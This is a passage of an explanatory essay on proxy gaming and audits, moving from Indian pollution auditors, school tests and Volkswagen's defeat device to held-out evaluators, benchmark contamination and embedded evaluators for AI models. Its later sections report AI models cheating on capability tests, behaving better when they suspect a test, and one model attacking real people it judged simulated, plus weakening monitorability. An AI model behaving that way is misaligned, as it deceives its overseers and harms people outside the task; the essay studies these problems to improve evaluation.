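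Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such a market in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution in their smoke and waste water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The official penalties for false reports were severe. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and for many of them proper sampling and analysis would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

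The researchers had engineering colleges take their own measurements at the same plants soon after the auditors' visits. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In plants under the old system, auditors reported 93% of readings as within this limit and 73% as in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 59% of readings over the limit and only 19% in that band. Auditors who invented figures seem to have chosen ones low enough to pass and ordinary enough not to attract attention.

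The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' circumstances in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and left a small profit.
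- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new rules, auditors became about 80% less likely to report a pollution reading as within the limit when it was really above it. Some audit firms worked for plants with and without the new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The change therefore didn't happen because the new system attracted firms that were more honest.

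About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Better detection thus reduced pollution mainly where the penalty was large.

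Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The reported readings rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate when they expected rechecks. Towards the end, the colleges rechecked some plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it, and audit firms that had recently experienced such a visit became more accurate at those plants. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. Rechecks would have little effect on an auditor whose future customers wanted leniency, and a central fund wouldn't stop plants from choosing a lenient auditor.

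False reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges put 14% of theirs there. Plants in both groups also knew when the auditors would visit, so they could run their filters or turn down their boilers for the day.

Gujarat didn't need an endless chain of checkers to keep its auditors honest. The colleges that rechecked the readings weren't eligible to audit plants of this size, so they had no customers among them to please, and they had to recheck only a fifth of the readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that took part in the project, reports that the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have any say over who inspects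 which plant.

### Tests that carry no stakes

The survey by Olken's engineers showed how far reported spending differed from actual spending. It deterred nobody, since villagers didn't hear about it until the surveyors arrived. In American schools, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) provides a similar comparison without punishing anyone. It tests samples of pupils in each state, and each pupil answers only some of the questions. There are no results for individual pupils or, usually, for schools, so teachers gain nothing by preparing pupils for it.

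Kentucky introduced a state test in the early 1990s and used it to reward schools that improved and penalize those that declined. In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of the RAND Corporation compared the test's results with NAEP's. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain, but scores on NAEP didn't rise at all. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests, but the gains on the state test were around four times as large.

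In 2000, another group at RAND found a similar discrepancy in Texas. Texas fourth-graders had improved more than the national average on NAEP's mathematics test, so some of the progress was real, but they had improved considerably more on the state's own test. The state test also showed the score gap between white pupils and pupils of color closing rapidly, whereas NAEP showed it widening slightly.

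A gap between scores on two tests can have causes other than gaming. A state may teach things that NAEP leaves out, and pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. But low effort can't easily explain a widening gap unless pupils were trying less each year, and a difference in content is a less convincing explanation for Kentucky, which had modelled its test partly on NAEP. Most likely, much of the improvement came from practice on the kinds of question the state used.

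NAEP can't deter that practice, because no school is penalized when the scores diverge. A state can learn from NAEP that its proxy has inflated, but not which schools inflated it. The state could test every school with NAEP and penalize those with large gaps, but schools would then prepare for NAEP too. The regulator therefore has to choose how much of a test's value as evidence to give up in order to use it as a deterrent. An ordinary audit avoids this tradeoff only if it measures something so close to the goal that preparing for it means doing the real work. Digging up a road to check how much rock it contains comes fairly close, since the easiest way to pass is to put enough rock in the road.

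### Worthless gifts and unproductive nodules

Some animals and plants also accept a partner on easily obtained evidence, then treat it worse if better evidence is unfavorable. Like tax offices, they rely on a later, more accurate check, but they usually check every partner, so they don't save effort by sampling.

The female nursery web spider can't see what is inside a male's silk-wrapped gift until she starts to eat it. In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) gave males an ordinary fly, a fly with extra protein, a worthless item or nothing. Males with worthless gifts were about as likely to mate as males with edible ones. But females ended the mating sooner when the gift was worthless, which left the male less time to transfer sperm.

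This penalty may be weak. Cynthia Graber reported for *Scientific American* that females laid almost as many eggs after mating with a deceiver as with an honest male, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Lying For Sex, Spider Style* concluded that deceivers father no fewer young. That holds for a female who mates once. If she mates again, sperm from several males compete to fertilize her eggs, and the male who transferred less is likely to father fewer of them. The penalty therefore depends on how often females mate with other males. Ghislandi (2017) mentions outright rejection as another possible risk of offering worthless gifts, while a male who offers a real gift must give up a meal or spend effort catching one.

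A weak penalty would help explain why worthless gifts are so common in the wild. Tuni (2014), in *Evolution of deceit by worthless donations in a nuptial gift-giving spider*, discusses how deceit could persist as a stable alternative to honesty, with each tactic doing better when it is rarer. In that case, females' checking of gifts limits gaming without ending it. It's also unclear whether the female is penalizing anything, because the male transfers sperm while she feeds, and a worthless gift may shorten the mating simply because she stops feeding sooner.

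Legumes present the same puzzle. Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules and feed the bacteria sugars. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. They get into the root through an exchange of chemical signals, but this exchange is a poor guide to how much nitrogen they will later provide, and a strain that kept the sugar for its own growth would seem to have an advantage.

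In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what happens to bacteria that provide their host plant with no nitrogen. They took a normally productive strain and replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had no nitrogen to convert. They tried this on whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. In each case, the deprived bacteria reproduced only about half as much as those in normal air. The plant appeared to cut the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules. Since the bacteria in both groups were genetically the same, the difference must have come from how much nitrogen they delivered or from the treatment itself, not from some other weakness of a cheating strain.

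Kiers and colleagues called this a sanction. Glen Weyl and others objected in 2010 that plants cut resources to any part that contributes too little, much as a tree lets a shaded branch die, so the response needn't have evolved to discipline bacteria. Megan Frederickson argued in 2013 that cheating rhizobia are too rare in nature for legumes to have evolved sanctions against them. Defenders could reply that cheats may be rare because the sanctions work. The same ambiguity arises when an audit office finds no cheating, since its audits may be deterring it or there may have been little to deter.

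The dispute over why the response evolved matters less for understanding what it does now. Bacteria that deliver less nitrogen leave fewer descendants whether or not the plant's ancestors ever encountered cheating strains. Unlike most human auditors, the plant also responds to the very thing it needs, nitrogen, or to something very close to it. A strain therefore can't easily pass the check without supplying nitrogen.

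### Tests that agents can recognize

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test year after year. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesels in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as the car's speed over time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test, but on the road it let the engine release up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

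In the two-effort model, an agent that can recognize inspections will game the measure whenever it isn't being inspected. Inspecting more often doesn't help, because each inspection has no chance of finding the gaming, so the expected penalty is zero however large the fine. The plants in Gujarat that could clean up on the day of an auditor's visit had a milder version of the same opportunity. An agent can recognize inspections without intending to deceive, since selection could lead it to behave well only when it encounters features that happen to accompany them.

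Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to detect. They had set out to measure how clean modern diesels were in everyday use, not to expose a fraud. Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Fines, settlements and repairs eventually cost it more than €30 billion. The risk of such a large penalty hadn't deterred the company, presumably because those responsible thought discovery was very unlikely.

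A regulator can make an audit harder to recognize by running it under agents' normal working conditions, but this makes the results less precise. Traffic, hills and weather all affect a car's emissions. When the European Union added road tests for new car models in 2017, it at first let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for errors in the portable instruments and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

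## Evaluators held out of AI training

AI developers can also check a policy with a held-out evaluator, which is a test, model or person whose verdicts affect neither what the policy learns nor which version of it the developers keep. Gao and colleagues tracked a gold score that the optimization never used directly, so they could see their policies' answers getting worse while the proxy score rose, which would otherwise have looked like progress.

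### How an evaluator stops being held out

The most obvious way to breach the separation between evaluator and training is to use the evaluator's verdicts as a reward. The evaluator then becomes part of the reward model, and the policy learns whatever raises its score. A similar breach happens by accident if the test's questions and answers appear in the training text, which researchers call contamination. The policy may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out, so its score partly measures memorization.

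A held-out evaluator's verdicts can also affect which policy developers end up with, even if they are never used as a training signal. Developers usually save many versions of a policy during training and try out variants with different settings. If they test them all and keep the top scorer, they are more likely to keep a version that happens to exploit the test, even though no version learned from it. Developers may also study the results, change the training data and test again. Over many rounds, they end up optimizing the policy for the test.

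Developers can do this with the best intentions. Suppose a test catches a certain kind of dishonesty 80% of the time, and they retrain the policy whenever it fails. If retraining never removes the dishonesty, each new version still has a 20% chance of passing. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 89%, and the developers may believe they have fixed the problem.

An evaluator whose verdicts never affected a decision would stay fully held out but would be of little use. Even withholding a model from release is a decision based on a verdict. Developers therefore have to limit how much they learn from an evaluator and save some of its questions for the most important decisions.

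### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing between models inflates the winner's score even if none of them games the test. Suppose developers have 20 versions of a model, each of which would correctly answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind. They give every version the same 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so luck will put some versions at 68% and others at 72%. The best score is on average about

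p + c√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions and c is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per version. With 20 versions, c is 1.87 and the winner scores about 73.8%. On fresh questions it would score 70% on average, like all the others.

| Versions tested | Best score, 500 questions | Best score, 2,000 questions | Winner's average score on fresh questions |
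|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 70% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 70% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 72.6% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 73.3% | 70% |

The table assumes that the versions make independent mistakes, but versions of one model tend to miss the same questions. This reduces the inflation, because luck that all the versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation with 20 versions would fall from 3.8 points to 2.7.

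Choosing the top scorer still makes sense when the versions really differ. If their true accuracies also had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the top scorer of 20 would lead the average by about 5.4 points, and half of that lead would be real. Developers can avoid reporting the whole lead as an improvement by testing the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Using the same test many times

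Correcting for selection is fairly easy if the developers fix the list of versions before they see any results, but much harder if each result influences what they try next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that a test set gives a valid estimate of accuracy only if the model is independent of it, and that the model is no longer independent once earlier results from that test set have guided the developers' choices.

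If someone who knows nothing about a subject enters a competition with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and submits 400 sets of random guesses, the best set will probably score about 55%. But if the entrant sees the score of each set, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote across all 400, the result will score about 69%. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and the vote combines this information. The entrant would still get about 50% on new questions.

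Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, limits how much each result reveals. It needs a training set, which the analyst can use freely, and a holdout set from the same source, which the analyst can't see. It works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a measure that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a model answers it correctly and 0 if not.
2. The algorithm computes the average on both sets.
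3. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst knew that number already, and learns only that it holds up.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 3 points, the algorithm would probably return 84% for a model that scores 84% in training and 83% on the holdout set. For a model that scores 92% and 81%, it would return a number near 81% and use up one unit of budget. The number of questions the algorithm can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

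A simpler argument in the same paper shows why revealing less helps so much. If developers choose a model without any information from a private test of 10,000 questions, the chance that its score is off by more than 3 points is at most 2exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.03²), or about 3 in 100 million. If they have learned k bits from the test, they could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, each of which might have led them to a different model. The chance of such an error is therefore at most 2ᵏ times that bound.

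After 20 pass-or-fail verdicts, that limit is still only about 3%. An exact score can take 10,001 values, so it gives developers far more information, and after two exact scores the argument no longer gives any guarantee. A long series of pass-or-fail checks also gives them little information if failures are rare. If developers run 1,000 checks but must stop at the second failure, only about 500,000 different records are possible, so the limit is about 1.5%. Dwork and colleagues base a second algorithm, SparseValidate, on this idea.

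These worst-case guarantees can be loose. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a formula for Thresholdout's accuracy. With a threshold of 3 points, the formula's margin of error at 95% confidence is at least about 13 points, however large the holdout set. The algorithm may be much more accurate in practice, but developers couldn't rely on the formula to tell which of two similarly scoring models is better.

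*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a method for competitions, where organizers mainly need to know each team's best result so far. The method compares each new submission with the team's best score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps the old score. With a margin of 1 point, a team at 70% still sees 70% after submitting a model that scores 70.6%, but sees 72% after submitting one that scores 72.3%. This defeats the random guesser, who relies on seeing many small differences.

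The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so the Ladder is not subject to a known proof that no efficient method can accurately answer too many adaptive questions of a more general kind. Its worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. If n is 10,000, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the error by only about 13%, but halving the error takes roughly eight times as many questions. Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle and found that it remained useful for ranking them.

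A team can get around the limit by opening several accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so ten accounts require about ten times as many.

These methods keep a score close to what the model would get on new questions of the same kind, but none of them makes the test a better measure of the goal. If padding an answer fools the grader on every question, a model that pads its answers will also score well on the new questions.

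### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, had a problem much like that of multiple accounts. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let a few favored companies test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against a previously equal opponent.

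Luck probably accounts for only a small part of those 100 points. If each variant received 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, its score would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of ten identical variants would gain about 17 by chance. Most of the simulated gain would then come from variants that voters like more. Such variants score higher because they fit the voters' taste more closely, and a company with a single attempt can't compete on equal terms. But when the researchers entered several variants on the real site, they found that a provider could gain from luck even if its models were identical or nearly so.

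The leaderboard could have prevented much of this by publishing every result, or by collecting new votes on each company's chosen variant before ranking it. New votes would remove the advantage of a lucky score, but companies would still benefit from having learned what voters like.

### Contaminated and retired benchmarks

Contamination is one reason some well-known benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are no longer useful. SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the main tests of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI had experts check the problems before publishing the set in August 2024.

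In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many problems were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed to solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that weren't in it either.

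The other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train on large amounts of public code. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce solutions or detailed wording from some of the problems. Another OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the notes to a later release of the software.

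The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so a model with no inside knowledge would have trouble scoring much above 84%. Gains beyond that point could well come from exposure to the answers. OpenAI curated the benchmark and competes on it, but others share its concerns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Developers can make contamination less likely by password-protecting test files, or by adding a unique string of characters to them so that companies can find copies in their training data and remove them. Both methods depend on people's cooperation. Writing new questions and keeping them private is safer. For GDPval, a test of professional work, experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, a process that OpenAI acknowledges takes a lot of resources.

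Keeping a test private doesn't prevent selection inflation, because a company that sees its scores can still choose the version that did best. The questions may also leak if someone runs them on a developer's own computers. Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, so it needs independent inspectors who can read it. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified by comparing the problem descriptions with the hidden tests. Replacing the questions regularly limits the harm from leaks, but someone has to keep writing good ones.

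A model can still cheat during a test that no one has leaked or optimized against. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. A model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has instead exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. One likely explanation is that models learn to take shortcuts in training and then do the same on tests they have never seen. Someone therefore needs to read samples of the model's work as well as its scores.

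### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test. Recent AI models often identify a situation as a likely test, so they may also behave differently when tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology experiments, in which people may act differently because they know they are taking part.

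Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases, the evaluator will record misbehavior in 2.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary cases, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of those. A larger test would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in ordinary cases. If the model suspected a test in every test case, the evaluator would learn nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

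A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it doesn't change the model's behavior, and there is little evidence on how often it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic measures how often its latest models seem to treat a situation as a test, but says little about how much this changes what they do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of its behavior. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a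 single task and tested only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work.

Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but bad behavior still counts as evidence. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation isn't real. A model that can mistake real people for part of a test may do the same in ordinary use, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested won't always make it look safer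 than it is.

The nearest equivalent to testing cars on the road is to watch what models do in ordinary use. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This monitoring has also become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. Monitoring can still catch a great deal, but evaluators can't assume it will make up for what their tests miss.

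### Who chooses, pays and redacts

An evaluator can be held out of training and still depend on the company it evaluates. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before then, and that it leaves out the company's monitoring and procedures, which also affect safety. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

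Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received equipment and office space. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which research AI safety or how models work. The table compares three of these arrangements.

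| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
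| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six people, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |

In all three cases, the company chose its evaluator. In Gujarat, the reforms took that choice away from the plants and paid auditors from a central fund. None of the three cases works quite like that, though payment is less of a problem. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no money from OpenAI for the project, only computing and other practical support. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million from other backers in the six months to August 2026.

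But evaluators also need access, and only the company can grant it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in 2027, but they haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if the company never pays it.

Critics have focused on how little the evaluators at OpenAI can see. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of another safety group, who objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't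 approved in advance.

Redaction limits what the public can learn even from an evaluator with broad access. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

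METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data for the review.

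All these arrangements are voluntary, but an Illinois law will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. That would stop them from declining to be inspected. Whether the reports are honest will depend on who picks the auditors, who can dismiss them and whether anyone rechecks their work. If developers hire their own auditors, the law could recreate Gujarat's old audit market.

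### What an evaluator can detect, and what happens next

A held-out evaluator can show that a policy's training score has risen more than its performance elsewhere, much as NAEP revealed inflated scores on state tests. It can detect only failures that its questions and judges can pick up, and only under conditions like those of the test. If its judges and the reward model both favor confident answers, the two scores will rise together and comparing them will not reveal the inflation.

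Detection alone also does not reduce the policy's gaming. Even if an evaluator examines every trained model, the expected penalty in the two-effort model is zero if the findings have no consequences. Developers could create a penalty by using the findings in training, but the evaluator would then no longer be held out, and the policy might learn to satisfy it without improving.

The consequences therefore have to fall on the developers. They can respond to a bad verdict by stopping the run, going back to an earlier version, collecting new human judgments for the reward model or delaying release. They should then test the corrected model with fresh questions and disclose how many versions they tried, since passing on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than passing on the first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix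 problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a dangerous flaw, but passing the same questions afterwards would show little. Goodfire's work feeds into development more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. That may well make the models better, but Goodfire's measurements then can't serve as a held-out check on them.

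Few of the published terms oblige anyone to act. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety, but the terms don't require a particular response to a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. A developer that had committed to delaying a release after a failed evaluation would have a reason to look for gaming before the evaluators arrived, much as village heads in Java had a reason to take audits seriously when an election was approaching.

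## Whether success in nature and institutions is evidence about AI

Peahens, schools and tax offices have been in proxy arms races for much longer than AI developers, and most of them still get some use from their proxies. Someone might reason from this precedent as follows:

1. Evolved and social systems face the same pressure towards proxy failure as AI training does.
2. Many of them keep their proxies useful anyway.
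3. They do so by using several cues, hiding or varying their criteria, correcting a gamed proxy in time, and auditing.
4. These mechanisms have counterparts in AI training, which work under similar conditions.

If all four premises are true, developers should be able to contain their proxies too.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described how AI systems that seek influence might game any standard people set for them, until people lost control. Hanson argues that this fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents who fail the people they work for. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* answers that human agents, such as fraudulent investors, do betray people as far as they can get away with it. In that case, the economic findings are reassuring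 about AI only if institutions or rivals could stop AI systems from abusing their power.

### Whether the pressure is the same

John and colleagues argue that cases as different as the Hanoi bounty and AI training reflect one core phenomenon, proxy failure. Experiments with reward models have shown that it occurs in AI training. But John and colleagues acknowledge that most formal models of proxy failure apply to only one field, and that it's unclear what a unified model would look like. Without one, we can infer that a reward model is under the same kind of pressure as a peahen's preference, but not that the pressure is equally strong.

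In their reply to commentators, they also distinguish open failure, where a proxy was poor to begin with, from closed failure, where a proxy became worse because agents optimized it. Only closed failure is part of an arms race. For example, a reward model trained without examples of legal advice may score it badly even if nobody trains a policy on the scores, and more data could fix that. When an institution replaces a poor measure with a better one, this isn't yet evidence that it can contain gaming.

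Deciding whether a proxy has failed at all is harder. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) describes two systems that adapt to each other, and argues that which one is in control depends on the wider system being considered. For example, an addict's long-term plans may fail while the brain's dopamine system works as it should.

In another commentary on the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that the peacock's tail is a failed proxy. If a peahen's goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, a showy mate is a good choice even if he is unhealthy, because his sons will inherit his tail and attract many mates. John and colleagues accept this as one valid view, but imagine an island where predators catch any peacock with an unusually long tail. The birds there would waste less energy on tails and do better on average than birds on an island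 without such predators, where each peahen's choice serves her own interests but leaves the population worse off.

Choosing the goal afterwards weakens the argument from precedent, because any failure can then be called a success. If the goal is whatever a surviving proxy promotes, every surviving proxy succeeds. An AI company could similarly claim that a reward model that favors flattery works well, because flattered users come back. A precedent is useful only if someone sets the goal first and measures it separately from the proxy, as Olken did by estimating how much rock was in each road.

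### Failures that left no trace

Proxies that lasted are easier to study than proxies that ruined their users. Suppose 1,000 institutions each adopt a proxy, but only 200 can contain theirs. Each year, 1% of the institutions that can contain their proxies collapse, compared with 10% of the others. After 30 years, about 148 of the 200 and 34 of the 800 are left. A researcher who looked only at the survivors would find that 81% had contained their proxies, but a new institution would have only a 20% chance of doing so, and AI developers are in the position of the new institution.

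The record can also be biased toward failures. People retell the Hanoi story because the bounty failed so absurdly, and a bounty that worked would attract less attention. Other failed proxies survive because nobody can see that they have failed. Milind Watve, an independent researcher, argues that this happens in science. A firm can check its measures against profit, but research funders cannot observe scientific progress as directly, so they may mistake large numbers of papers for success.

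Biologists have long disagreed about whether a signal's survival shows that it is reliable. According to theories of honest signalling, it probably does, because selection would have removed females who trusted a useless signal. In Amotz Zahavi's version, a wasteful ornament is reliable because only a fit male can bear the burden. Richard Prum argues instead that females' tastes can sustain ornaments that indicate nothing about health, and he calls the result decadence. His example is the club-winged manakin, a small South American bird whose modified wings may have won individual males more mates but made the species less likely to survive. If he is right, a proxy can look stable for a very long time while it harms the population that uses it.

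The answer often depends on which parts of the system a researcher assumes have stopped changing. Keith Harris, another commentator, points out that in models like Zahavi's, the marginal cost of a signal is fixed. If males can lower that cost faster than they adjust how much they invest in the signal, even costly signals will eventually inflate, and only signals whose level males can barely change will be stable.

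Economists have similarly treated the existence of a practice in firms as evidence that it is optimal. But a firm may still be using a bad measure because it hasn't yet lost business over it. There is even less reason to assume that AI training has reached a stable state, because developers keep replacing their policies and reward models, and training constantly searches for easier ways to raise the score.

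A stable proxy can also be very inaccurate. Nonacs gives the example of the bright colors that warn predators of poisonous prey. Many harmless species mimic these colors, yet predators rarely stop heeding them. Suppose a predator gains 1 unit of benefit from eating a harmless animal and loses 20 from eating a poisonous one. It should then avoid brightly colored prey as long as more than 1 in 21 are poisonous, so the signal could survive even if 95% of the animals displaying it were mimics. Its persistence is mainly evidence that eating a poisonous animal is very harmful.

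The regulation of medicines is one documented success. John and colleagues describe how drug companies repeatedly found ways around the rules during the twentieth century, and regulators repeatedly responded. Medicines still became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure, but advances in medical science must explain some of this improvement. Randomized experiments can separate the effect of a policy from other causes. They also avoid survivorship bias, because researchers choose the villages or factories before anyone knows how they will turn out. The experiments in Java and Gujarat are therefore stronger evidence that better auditing can reduce gaming than any number of long-lived institutions.

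### What else may explain the successes

An experiment measures the effect of adding a mechanism to existing conditions, and the mechanism may not work without those conditions. In Java, for example, audits worked best where the village head would soon face an election.

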